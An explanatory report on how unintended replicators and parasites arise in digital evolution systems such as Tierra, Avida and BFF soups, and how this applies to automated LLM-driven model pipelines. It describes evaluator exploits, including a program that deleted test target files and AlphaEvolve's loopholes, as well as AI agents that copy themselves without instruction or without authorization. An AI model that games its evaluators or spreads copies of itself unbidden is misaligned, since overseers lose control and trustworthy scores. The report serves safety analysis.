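# Unintended replicators in digital evolution and in automated AI model pipelines

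## Replicators, selection and automated model pipelines

Digital evolution is evolution that takes place inside a computer. A researcher fills memory with a population of small programs, or of data describing something else, such as a robot's body, and lets three processes run: copying, variation among the copies, and selection, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. None of this needs DNA. As *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) points out, copying a data structure in memory is enough for replication, and randomly changing a few of its elements is enough for mutation.

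People who run such populations repeatedly find behaviours that nobody designed. Lehman and colleagues asked their field for examples, received 90 and published 32. Some evolved programs run a neighbour's copying code, and others score well on a test without doing the task. AI developers now run systems with the same three processes, in which a language model writes the variants and software scores them. Whether similar behaviours can appear in these systems depends on how they copy and score variants.

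### Two ways to select

An engineer who wants to evolve a walking robot writes a fitness function, which is code that scores each variant's behaviour, for example by the distance the robot covers before it falls. The software then breeds from the variants with the highest scores. AI researchers use other names for what does the scoring, such as verifier, grader or benchmark. Here, "evaluator" means any code, test or model that scores the variants.

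The alternative is to set no target. Programs must copy themselves on a shared machine where processor time and memory are scarce. Fitness here means only leaving more descendants, which a program does by copying itself faster. In *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) trace this approach back to the computer viruses of the 1980s, which spread from machine to machine but did not evolve. Steen Rasmussen then added mutation to Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's resources, though most of the results were too unstable for experiments. A year later Thomas Ray built Tierra, the first system in which populations of self-copying programs evolved well enough to study.

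Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, combines the two approaches. Its programs copy themselves, instruction by instruction, but the experimenter can give extra processor time to any program that completes a chosen computation, such as adding two numbers. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios for AI, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from open "ecosystem" scenarios.

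In systems that select with a fitness function, the surrounding software usually does the copying. A robot's controller, for example, contains no instructions for making another controller. With this built-in copying, a variant needs only a good score to multiply. It doesn't have to copy itself, which was the hard part for the programs in Core War and Tierra.

### Replicators, parasites and exploits

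Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in the 1970s so that evolutionary theory could cover more than genes. He later defined it very broadly as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). His narrower category, the active replicator, covers only those that influence their own chance of being copied. The narrower sense is the useful one for software, so here a replicator is anything whose copies resemble it and whose features affect how many copies it leaves. A chain letter with instructions to send on ten copies fits this definition because its text causes people to copy it, whereas a page in a stack that a clerk photocopies does not, because every page is copied once whatever its text.

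"Resemble" is deliberately weaker than "match". Dawkins thought replicators needed high copying fidelity. Peter Godfrey-Smith and others argue that natural selection requires only variation, differences in reproductive success, and some tendency for offspring to resemble their parents. The weaker requirement suits systems in which a language model rewrites the parent, because few of the offspring are exact copies.

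A replicator can also be smaller than the variant that carries it. Dawkins argued that sexual organisms are not replicators, because each generation breaks up the parents' combinations of genes and only stretches of DNA last. An offspring program may likewise share only one function with its parent, and in that case the function is the replicator.

A parasite is a variant that cannot copy itself on its own and reproduces by using another variant's machinery or resources. Some Tierra programs did this by running the copying code of others. Avida researchers have deliberately added parasites, as programs that live inside a host and run on processor time taken from it.

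An evaluator exploit is a way of scoring well without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. Because the test was so short, a single fall gave them a high average speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

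Fixes of this kind can fail. Peter Krcah evolved digital creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This sometimes produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot up as it toppled and scored almost ten times better without jumping.

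An exploit need not be a replicator. A falling tower copies nothing, and it would still have been an exploit if Sims had scored one tower and deleted it. Replicators can also exist without an exploit. As O'Neill explains in *Digital Evolution* (2003), a new Avida organism can only copy itself, which is what its programmers wrote it to do. Descendants that come to compute logic functions earn more processor time and leave more copies, which the researchers also wanted.

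The troublesome replicators are unintended ones, which spread because of their effect on copying, scoring or retention, and not because they do the job the designers wanted. The Tierra parasites are an example. Sims's tower can be a harmless curiosity in a one-off test, but it becomes an unintended replicator in a breeding population, because the software copies whatever scores well and the tower's offspring fall over too.

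An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands as well as produce text. An agent that copies itself because someone told it to differs from an unintended replicator, because copying is its assigned task. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), for example, defines the task as autonomously creating a running, separate copy with the same functionality on a device the system can reach.

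*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) adds that an agent replicates without Darwinian evolution when it copies the file holding its weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), because the copy is perfect. That seems right for a single agent and its clones. In a population of agents that already differed, those that copied themselves more often could still become more common, but perfect copying would never produce new variants.

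Some agents have also copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and some have exploited weaknesses in other machines to copy themselves without authorization. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite both as grounds for urgent regulation, but write that such copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The ability came from how developers built and trained the models, not from generations of ancestors competing to copy themselves.

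### Generate, score, retain

An automated model pipeline generates variants of programs, agents or models, scores them and keeps some as the basis for the next round, with little human review. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a clear example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran it on 67 mathematical problems and describe the loop in detail in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*.

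A run begins with a few simple programs. In each round the software picks some of the better-scoring programs so far as parents and passes them to a large language model (LLM), which writes altered versions. The evaluator, which the user typically supplies, runs each new program and returns a score, such as the density of a packing the program has found. Georgiev and colleagues call the evaluator the "fitness function", and they mention a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the problem set-up.

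LLM-driven evolution differs from older digital evolution mainly in how it produces variation. Instead of changing instructions at random, an LLM makes edits that follow the syntax of the code and draw on the logic of the parent programs and on advice from the user. It can probably also carry a trick from one lineage (a variant with its ancestors and descendants) into another if it reads programs from both.

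Every pipeline also needs a retention rule that determines which variants to keep. A simple rule is to keep only the current best variant. Some pipelines instead store past variants in an archive and draw new parents from it, so a variant can have offspring long after a better one has appeared.

Pipelines differ most in what the offspring inherit:

- **Source code.** AlphaEvolve works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, where its predecessor FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, each program is a search procedure that tries to improve the best mathematical object found so far. That object passes down as well, separately from the program that found it.
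- **Prompts.** *CoEvolve* (2026) gives EvoPrompt as an early case, in which the evolving thing is the text of an instruction to a model. *SePO* (2026) changes only an agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, and leaves code, weights and tools alone.
- **Agent scaffolds.** A scaffold is the code around a model that decides what the model sees, which tools it can call and what happens to its output. *SePO* contrasts its own method with archive-based searches that keep a population of coding agents and score them on a fixed benchmark.
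- **Weights.** Further training changes the weights, and the next version starts from the changed ones.
- **Training data.** One model's output can become another model's training material. A trait can then pass between models even though nobody copies a file of code or weights.

The list could be longer. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) counts memory, tools and workflows as separate things that agents evolve. Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers attach to a model.

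Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, put most of this into one formula. They write an agent's state at step t as θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ), where M is the model's parameters, C its prompts and memory, T its tools and W its architecture. The next state is

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. The formula follows one agent through time. A pipeline with a population has many such states at once, and they compete for places in the next round.

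### How fast a trait spreads

Suppose a fraction p of a population carries some trait, and carriers leave on average w times as many copies as non-carriers. The odds of the trait are p/(1 − p), the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. Each round multiplies that ratio by w, so after n rounds

odds = wⁿ × starting odds.

A trait that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. With w = 1.2, the odds reach 0.96 after 25 rounds and 1.16 after 26, so the trait passes 50% in round 26. A 20% advantage is therefore enough for a replicator to spread through most of a population (a takeover) within a fairly short run.

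All this assumes that every copy keeps the trait. If only a fraction t of a carrier's copies do, the share of carriers after one round is

p′ = wtp / (wp + 1 − p).

While the trait is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and each round multiplies the trait's share by about wt, so the trait spreads only when wt is greater than 1. The table gives how long the trait takes to pass 50% with perfect copying, and the fidelity below which it cannot spread.

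| Advantage w | Rounds from 1% to past 50%, if t = 1 | t must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.50 |

Above the threshold, imperfect copying still keeps the trait from spreading to the whole population. Its share levels off at (wt − 1)/(w − 1), which for w = 1.2 is 70% when t = 0.95 and 40% when t = 0.9.

The biologist George Williams built a similar condition into his 1966 definition of a gene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required a selection bias equal to several or many times the rate at which the hereditary information changes by itself. The condition wt > 1 is less strict. When the advantage (w − 1) and the rate of loss (1 − t) are both small, the advantage only has to be slightly larger than the rate of loss.

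The formula describes averages, but in a real population a trait can appear and never take over, because a trait that starts in a single variant can die out by chance. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, a new trait in a large population dies out about 69% of the time, even with perfect copying.

The value of w can also change. A parasite loses its advantage as hosts become scarce. A trick that raises every program's score equally gives its carrier no advantage. For example, one evolved program deleted the target files that the test compared outputs with, so competing programs got perfect scores too.

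The formula also assumes that non-carriers never acquire the trait independently. This simplification is reasonable for random mutation but much less so for an LLM, which may well write the same exploit many times from scratch. If twenty variants share an exploit, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor or acquired it separately, and only inheritance would be evidence of a replicator. Telling these cases apart requires records of which variant descended from which.

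### Three questions for every case

1. What passes from parent to copy?
2. What does the copying?
3. Can a variant affect its own score or its own retention?

An answer to question 1 should name the smallest thing that persists, whether that is a whole program or a single line in a prompt, because t depends on it. A system prompt copied word for word may keep a trait almost perfectly, while a model that learns from another model's output may pick up only part of it.

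Question 2 separates programs that copy themselves from those copied by the surrounding software. A Tierra-style parasite copies itself by running another program's copying code. It can't do this where the surrounding software does all the copying, though a variant could still use a rival's memory, tools or results.

Every variant affects its score by doing the task well or badly, so question 3 is about any other route, such as write access to a file that the evaluator reads. Lin and colleagues note that, in general, parts of f, the rule that produces the next version of an agent, belong to the agent's own state. They give the example of Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own policy code. In a system like that, the answers to all three questions can change from one round to the next.

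## Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray had studied tropical rain forests for fifteen years before he wrote Tierra. Ray (1993) recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* that he expected to spend years improving the design. His plans changed on the night of 3 January 1990, when he first let a self-copying program run freely and its descendants began to exploit one another.

Tierra has no fitness function, and its programs have to copy themselves. Ray's parasites had lost the copying code but still spread faster than the complete programs around them.

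### The simulated computer

Ray built Tierra as a simulated computer, partly so that evolving code could not spread to real machines. Its memory, the "soup", held about 60,000 instructions in most of the runs that Ray (1991) describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*.

Several artificial life researchers had warned Ray that random changes to machine code would produce only junk. He responded with a very small instruction set. Tierra has 32 instructions of five bits each, so flipping any bit turns one legal instruction into another. Ray estimates that some versions of Redcode, the language of Core War, have about 10¹¹ instructions, because each of their ten operations comes with numbers that mutation can also change.

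Tierra programs contain no numeric addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a pattern, which Ray called a template. Templates are made from two of the 32 instructions, which do nothing when they run and serve only as markers, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern. The search runs outward through memory up to a limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, and can continue past the edge of the program that started it.

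Each program has its own simulated processor. A routine called the slicer gives every processor a short turn, one after another. Ray could make all turns equally long, which favours short programs because they need fewer steps per copy. He could also make turns proportional to program size, which removes most of that advantage.

A second routine, the reaper, frees space once programs fill about 80% of the memory. It kills the program at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it executes an instruction that fails, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. A dead program loses its processor and its memory allocation, but its code stays in place until something overwrites it.

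Under the last rule, a program can write only to its own block of memory and to one other block that it claims for an offspring, but it can read and execute code anywhere.

Variation came from random errors. Ray usually set the system to flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and one bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed. Instructions also occasionally gave slightly wrong results, such as adding two instead of one.

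### How one flipped bit makes a parasite

Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. He originally wrote it to debug the simulator, and it only copies itself. The commented listing in Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* numbers the instructions from 0 and divides roughly as follows.

| Instructions | Contents |
|---|---|
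| 0–3 | Template 1111, which marks the start |
| 4–22 | Code that locates the start and the end and subtracts one from the other to get the length |
| 23–39 | Reproduction loop: claim memory for an offspring, call the copy procedure, separate from the offspring, repeat |
| 40–74 | Copy procedure, which opens with the template 1100 |
| 75–79 | Template 1110, which marks the end, and one spacer |

The template for the end (1110) and the template for the copy procedure (1100) differ by a single bit, in the third position. In the copy procedure's template, that position is instruction 42. Flipping the bit has these effects:

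1. A program is born with the template at 40–43 reading 1110 instead of 1100.
2. When the program measures itself, it searches forward for 1110. It reaches the altered template before the real end marker and calculates its length as 45.
3. It claims 45 instructions' worth of memory for its offspring and calls the copy procedure by searching for 1100. Its own copy procedure no longer has that label, so the search has to find a neighbour's.
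4. The neighbour's code copies whatever the calling processor's registers specify. They hold the mutant's own address and the length 45, so the code copies instructions 0 to 44.
5. The offspring has no copy procedure at all. It ends just after the altered template, which is now a correct end marker. It therefore measures itself accurately as 45 instructions long, calls a neighbour's copy procedure and produces offspring like itself.

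The parasite breaks none of Tierra's rules. It runs the host's code on its own processor and writes only to memory it has claimed. The host loses neither processor time nor code, and the parasite harms it only by competing with it for space. The parasite passes its whole string of 45 instructions to each copy, using code from a different lineage to do the copying.

Parasites can reproduce faster than the ancestor because they are shorter. The ancestor's copy loop takes ten steps for each instruction it copies, which accounts for about 800 of the 813 steps the ancestor needs for every copy after its first. At the same rate, a parasite needs about 460 steps per copy. If turns are of equal length, it can make roughly 1.75 copies in the time the ancestor makes one. If turns are proportional to size, the ancestor gets 80 steps for every 45 the parasite gets, and the difference in copying speed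 almost disappears. Consistent with this, Ray found that small parasites multiplied when his settings favoured small programs.

The advantage also depends on how many hosts are nearby. As parasites replace hosts, more parasites have no copy procedure within the search limit. Their calls fail, each failure moves them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover, and the parasites increase again. Ray compares this with the Lotka–Volterra cycle, the linked rise and fall of predators and prey. If parasites replaced every host, they would die out too, because they would have no copying code left to run.

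### Resistance, capture and cheating

In some runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated for long periods, and the parasites that kept appearing failed to spread. Ray tested this resistance by putting one 45-instruction parasite between two of these programs. The parasite reproduced a little and soon vanished, whereas the same parasite placed with the ancestor settled into a lasting cycle. Ray gives no mechanism for the resistance.

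Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame these hosts' resistance. Ray tested 15 types of that size against a resistant host, and only one could coexist with it, so length can't explain that parasite's success. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions in place of the spacer at position 39. Ray could not say where the seven came from or how they overcame the resistance.

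In the next stage, which is much better understood, some hosts evolved a way to capture the processor of any parasite that used their copy procedure. Ray called them hyper-parasites. The one he analysed had 80 instructions, 19 of which differed from the ancestor's. Two changes made the capture possible. The ancestor's copy procedure ends by returning the processor to whatever code called it, which may be a parasite's. The hyper-parasite's copy procedure instead jumps into its own reproduction loop, so the parasite's processor stays inside the host's code.

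The second change makes the hyper-parasite measure itself again after every copy, whereas the ancestor does so only once in its life. Measuring stores the program's address and length in the registers of whichever processor is running the code. If a parasite's processor is running it, the hyper-parasite's address and length replace the parasite's. The parasite therefore copies itself once, and from then on its processor copies the hyper-parasite.

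A hyper-parasite can copy itself alone, so it is not a parasite by this report's definition, but it gains extra processor time when parasites are present. An ordinary parasite takes only information from its host and leaves the host's processor untouched, so the hyper-parasite's method is far more damaging. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

That left memory full of closely related programs, and some of their descendants came to depend on each other. In one 61-instruction type, the jump back to self-measurement searches for a template that is at the end of the program, not the beginning. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the search finds the template at the end of that neighbour. The processor then runs past the neighbour's end into the start of the original program, where it needed to go. Without such a neighbour, the program cannot reproduce.

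According to Ray, selection favoured this because it allowed the programs to shrink. They were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates had three markers instead of four. Three markers give only eight possible patterns, but by passing jumps between neighbours, the programs could use some patterns for two purposes.

It also left a weakness that other programs could exploit. A processor passing from one program to the next briefly runs whatever lies between them. The programs that evolved to occupy this space were 27 instructions long, and Ray called them cheaters. A cheater loaded its own address and length into the passing processor's registers, then sent the processor to the neighbour's code at a point after the self-measurement step. The neighbour's code never corrected the registers, so the processor copied the cheater.

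The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

### Experiments with mutation switched off

Ray also wanted to study competition among existing programs without new ones appearing. He set the mutation rate to zero, but the programs kept evolving because parasites were moving pieces of code between programs and producing offspring unlike either source. Ray did not know the mechanism but suspected that parasites encountered dead or half-copied code as readily as live code. For experiments with parasites, he therefore added a rule that every program's offspring had to be identical to their parent.

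In several experiments that paired self-copying types of different lengths, small differences in length alone barely mattered. Programs of 79 instructions coexisted in stable cycles with programs of 80 and 81. With programs of 82, the cycle stayed stable for about 4 million instructions and then became irregular, with neither type ahead. The shorter type had a clear advantage only against programs of 90, and the 93-instruction type went extinct after about 6 million instructions. An inefficient program could still lose quickly to a slightly shorter one. An 89-instruction type disappeared in under a million instructions because it executed about 40% more instructions than normal for each copy.

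In one experiment, Ray started with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. He then set up the same community again and added the 45-instruction parasite. This time 15 of the 20 host sizes survived, along with the parasite.

Ray compares the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence stops a few strong competitors from eliminating the rest. He describes one run with the parasite and one without, so chance might explain part of the difference, and he did not test how the parasite protected the weaker hosts. Still, the population with the parasite was the more diverse of the two, which is a reason not to use diversity as a sign of health.

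A later dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, addressed the question by adding a designed predator to Tierra. To survive and reproduce, the predator had to take processor time from other programs, and this reliably produced Lotka–Volterra-type cycles.

Ray also cut the ancestor into two overlapping programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, each with part of the copying code. Neither could reproduce without the other, but together they both reproduced and formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether such partnerships ever evolved without help.

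### What Ray built and what evolved

In Tierra, Ray wrote the ancestor's copying code, let programs execute each other's instructions, and made template searches run past a program's own boundary. He also supplied the errors that cause mutation and the reaper that makes space for offspring. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that "nothing else was predefined" beyond the workings of the computer itself, a large exception that covers these design choices. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) contrasts Tierra's ready-made self-copiers with systems in which replicators arise without an ancestor.

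A Tierra program relies on the simulated operating system even to copy itself. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* compares Tierra with John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which carries a description of all its own parts: one that interprets instructions, one that copies them and one that controls the process. A Tierra program encodes only the part that copies. The operating system interprets the instructions and controls the process, so mutation cannot change how either is done.

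Critics asked whether Ray had built in the parasites as well. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Highfield (1993) reports that the Oxford scientist Robert May found the work stimulating but wondered whether its conclusions were "perhaps inadvertently built into the program". Ray replied that he was not clever enough to have built in such a rich ecology.

May had a point about the first parasite. It differs from the ancestor by one bit, and Ray's settings make that flip almost inevitable. At his copying error rates, a given bit flips about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births. A soup full of ancestors produces about 1,200 births per million instructions, so copying errors alone should cause this flip every 4 to 10 million instructions. Random flips elsewhere in memory make it happen sooner. Ray reports that parasites typically emerged within the first few million instructions, which roughly matches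 these estimates.

May's objection is weaker for the later stages. The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and it is hard to see how anyone could have planned the cheaters, because they exploit a form of cooperation that had to evolve first. Ray made it possible for programs to run each other's code, but he wrote no program that depended on it. If he had confined template searches to each program's own memory, the 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced. Avida prevents this kind of parasitism by giving each program a separate memory.

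A program from one of the longest runs exploited the slicer instead of its neighbours. Ray had made each program's turn on the processor proportional to the memory it claimed, so that long programs would not be at a disadvantage. After 15 billion instructions, he found this program, which was 36 instructions long but claimed space for 72. It doubled its measured length just before asking for memory, and so received twice the processor time. The doubled length also upset the counter that stopped the copy loop, so the program counted down twice for every instruction it copied.

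This is the closest thing in Tierra to an evaluator exploit. The slicer used claimed memory as a measure of program length, and a program evolved that claimed more memory than its length required. This required only three extra steps in a loop of 18 and doubled the program's processor time. Unlike the first parasite, the program did not need a nearby host's copy procedure.

Ray concluded from his results that, in general, whatever does the copying determines the fitness function. In a genetic algorithm, which breeds from the variants that score best, the simulator does the copying, so its designer sets one criterion for all of them. In Tierra, programs copy themselves, and each one's success depends on the others around it. Ray quotes the theorist Cariani's warning that devices of this second kind would "not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because their criteria might diverge from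 ours. The rule is helpful, but it makes genetic algorithms sound safer than they are. Karl Sims's simulator did all the copying of his block creatures, yet it still produced towers that fell over, which was not what he wanted.

### Whether the novelty continued

Ray said he would count a system as living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, in which new forms never stop appearing. He believed Tierra qualified. Later researchers mostly disagreed, and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* concludes that Tierra's programs do not meet Ray's definition.

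Standish made the most direct measurement in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*. He ran Tierra for 6 billion instructions and gave each program turns proportional to its size, so that programs were free to grow. They grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion instructions of the run. To measure how much of each program mattered, Standish sorted programs into 26 types by how they behaved when paired with one another, then estimated how many different programs would behave the same way as each type. A program counted as more complex if it had fewer such alternatives.

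None of the 26 types was more complex than the ancestor, which had a complexity of about 70 instructions. A program that appeared after 3.3 billion executed instructions was 397 instructions long but had a complexity of only about 34, so most of its added length did nothing. Standish cautions that the run was not especially long by Tierra's standards and that real complexity might build up slowly in the unused code. A type 45 instructions long, the same length as Ray's first parasite, had appeared by about 2 million executed instructions.

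Growth in length can itself endanger a community. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, about 8% of an 80-instruction program's offspring contain a copying error, compared with about 63% for a 1,000-instruction program. Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted" because hardly any offspring resembled their parents closely enough to keep working.

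Standish thinks that programs in Tierra soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Taylor puts more weight on how little the programs can do to each other. He sorts Tierra's innovations into more efficient code and new ways of dealing with neighbours, and calls them "more-of-the-same". Write protection is part of the reason. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) points out that it keeps programs from destroying each other but also isolates them and limits how they can interact. Most other artificial evolutionary systems also stop gaining complexity at some point, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

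These doubts concern evolution over billions of instructions, but the first parasites need only a few million, so a system far too limited for open-ended evolution can still produce them. They may not last. Ray (1995) found that parasites generally died out by about halfway through runs with higher mutation rates. By then, selection had made the self-copying programs very compact. The shortest one Ray had found in his earlier runs had 22 instructions, fewer than half as many as the original parasite, and needed 146 steps for its first copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. When hosts are that short, a parasite gains little by leaving out the copy procedure. Parasites persisted throughout runs with lower mutation rates, where programs became compact more slowly.

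## Self-copying programs that arose from random code

Tierra started from an ancestor that Ray wrote by hand, so it could not show whether copying code can arise without a programmer. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google published an experiment that starts from random bytes, with no fitness function and no built-in copying. Self-copying programs still appear and take over. Google researchers returned to the experiment in 2026, first to measure how hard such programs are to find, then to see what happens when the programs also have a task to solve.

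### A soup without an ancestor

The experiment fills a "soup" with thousands of tapes, each a string of 64 random bytes. Each tape is a program in BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. In Antikythera's *Origins*, the first chapter of a 2025 book, Agüera y Arcas describes a version with seven instructions. They move a pointer along the tape, change the byte under it, copy bytes, and repeat stretches of code. A byte can take 256 values, so only about 2.7% of the bytes in a new tape are instructions, and the computer skips the rest.

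The software then repeats three steps:

1. Pick two tapes at random and join them into one tape of 128 bytes.
2. Run the joined tape as a single program, with a limit on the number of steps in case it never stops.
3. Cut the tape in half and return both halves to the soup, including any changes the program made to them.

The software also occasionally replaces a byte with a random one. At first, an average interaction carries out only a couple of operations, which usually have no effect.

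If a tape has a working copy loop, and one pointer starts on its first byte and the other on its partner's, the loop can copy a byte, advance both pointers and repeat until it has overwritten the whole partner. Two copies then return to the soup. The soup has neither Tierra's reaper nor its write protection, so a program reproduces by overwriting another one.

In one run that Agüera y Arcas describes, whole-tape copying took over after about 15 million interactions. In another, the first program that could copy a whole tape appeared just before 6 million. The change was sudden, and the number of operations per interaction rose into the thousands. The team got the same basic result in several other languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a 1976 microprocessor. They ran the Z80 programs on a 200 by 200 grid, where each program interacted only with its neighbours.

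Agüera y Arcas attributes the replicators to mergers between pieces of code. In his account, single instructions occasionally produce other instructions. Short pieces of code then begin to copy stretches of tape, often to arbitrary places, and these pieces combine until one program copies a whole tape. He considers these mergers "far more important than random mutation" as a source of novelty, and notes that complex replicators emerge even with mutation switched off.

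### Detecting a replicator before it spreads

The 2024 team recognised replicators by compressing the soup. Random bytes hardly compress, whereas a soup full of similar programs shrinks considerably. This method reveals a takeover but can't detect a replicator that exists in only one copy, so Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested programs in *BFF* one at a time. Agüera y Arcas worked on both the original study and this reassessment.

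Their detector works as follows:

1. Put the program in the first half of a 128-byte tape, fill the second half with random bytes, and run the tape.
2. Move the contents of the second half into the first half, fill the second half with new random bytes, and run the tape again. Continue until the tape has run five times.
3. Do the whole sequence nine times, with different random bytes each time.
4. Compare the nine final tapes. Count the positions, out of 64, where at least three of the first halves match the original program. Then count the positions where at least three of the second halves match one another. The lower count is the score.

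A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator. Knierim and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but any threshold above about 20 gives similar results. Noise alone would score close to zero, because three or more of nine random strings have the same byte at only about one position in 800.

The random partners ensure that the program does not depend on a particular neighbour, and the five successive runs ensure that its copies can copy themselves too. The detector does not require a perfect match, because some replicators leave unused bytes of their partner in place. The number of runs is odd because some replicators invert themselves each time they copy, and after five runs the first half of the tape contains the fourth copy, which is the right way round again.

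The detector misses programs that copy themselves to a different position in their partner. It would also miss a parasite like those in Tierra, since random bytes contain no copying code for it to use. It can also give false positives. Knierim and colleagues describe a tape of alternating bytes, 128 and 130, with a four-byte copying routine near the start. Each copy shifts the contents by two positions, but 56 of the 64 bytes still match after five runs because the pattern repeats. The tape passes the test, although the routine would eventually wrap around the end and be lost.

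### How many programs before the first replicator

Knierim and colleagues ran the soup 100 times and found the first replicator after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to testing 5 million programs. They compared this figure with searches in which a computer generates random tapes that never interact.

| Where the programs come from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
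|---|---|
| The soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes the two pointers more likely to start exactly 64 bytes apart, at the same place in each program. With this last distribution, the search needs to test about 53 times fewer programs than the soup does. Knierim and colleagues give a factor of about 25, but they seem to be comparing the number of programs tested in the search with the number of interactions in the soup.

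The results weaken the case for mergers, because a search without any interaction can be much faster than the soup. But someone who knew which bytes were instructions designed the byte distributions for the two fastest searches, whereas the soup began with all byte values equally likely. When random sampling also used equally likely values, it was about six times slower than the soup. The soup seems to gain much of its advantage by filling up with instructions before any replicator exists, since random sampling with the soup's byte frequencies was three times faster than the soup.

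Random sampling also replaces every byte each time, whereas an interaction in the soup changes only 1% to 2% of the bytes before a takeover begins. Knierim and colleagues therefore tried gradual mutation, again without interaction. The table gives the number of programs tested before the first replicator.

| Chance that each byte mutates | All values equally likely | Soup's frequencies | Half instructions | Half instructions or 64 |
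|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 440 million | 19 million | 4.1 million | 990,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 million | 10 million | 2.1 million | 520,000 |

At these rates, the soup is two to four times faster than mutation that uses the soup's own byte frequencies, and 40 to 90 times faster than mutation with all values equally likely. Only the hand-designed distributions are faster than the soup. Knierim and colleagues fairly conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search, but it is still faster than gradual mutation without a hand-designed distribution.

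Earlier work with Avida had shown that the mix of instructions strongly affects how often random programs can copy themselves. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, generated a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions and found 58 replicators. They then generated another billion, using each of Avida's 26 instructions as frequently as it occurred in those 58, and found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many.

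They had predicted a smaller gain, using the approximation

E = 26^(L(1 − H)),

where E is the factor by which replicators become more common, L is the length of the program and H is the entropy of the instruction frequencies, a measure of how evenly the instructions occur. H is 1 when all 26 are equally common. With L = 15 and H = 0.91, the formula gives about 81. It ignores combinations of instructions that work well together, which may be why the real gain was larger. Uneven frequencies help only if they resemble those of actual replicators. Leaving out the instruction that separates an offspring from its parent would also lower H, but then no program could reproduce.

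A language model that has learned from working code is far more likely to produce useful combinations than any of these generators. The time needed to find a particular piece of code by searching random bytes is therefore a poor guide to how soon an automated model pipeline might produce it.

### How rare replicators are among short programs

In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions, about 209 billion in all, and found that 914 could replicate, or about one in 230 million. They also tested all 8 billion programs of seven instructions and found no replicators.

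All 914 replicators contain three particular instructions, which copy a single instruction, allocate memory for an offspring and split the offspring off. Avida's designers supplied these operations, so only their combination was left to chance. How rare replicators are therefore depends heavily on the programming language. Adami and LaBar point out that replicators would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "copy this whole program".

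Longer programs need not be less likely to replicate. If a 15-instruction replicator needed one exact sequence, Adami and LaBar calculate, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would take about 50,000 years to find it. Their 58 replicators in a billion show that most of the instructions can vary. They measure how much has to be right as

I = −log₂₆(fraction of programs that replicate).

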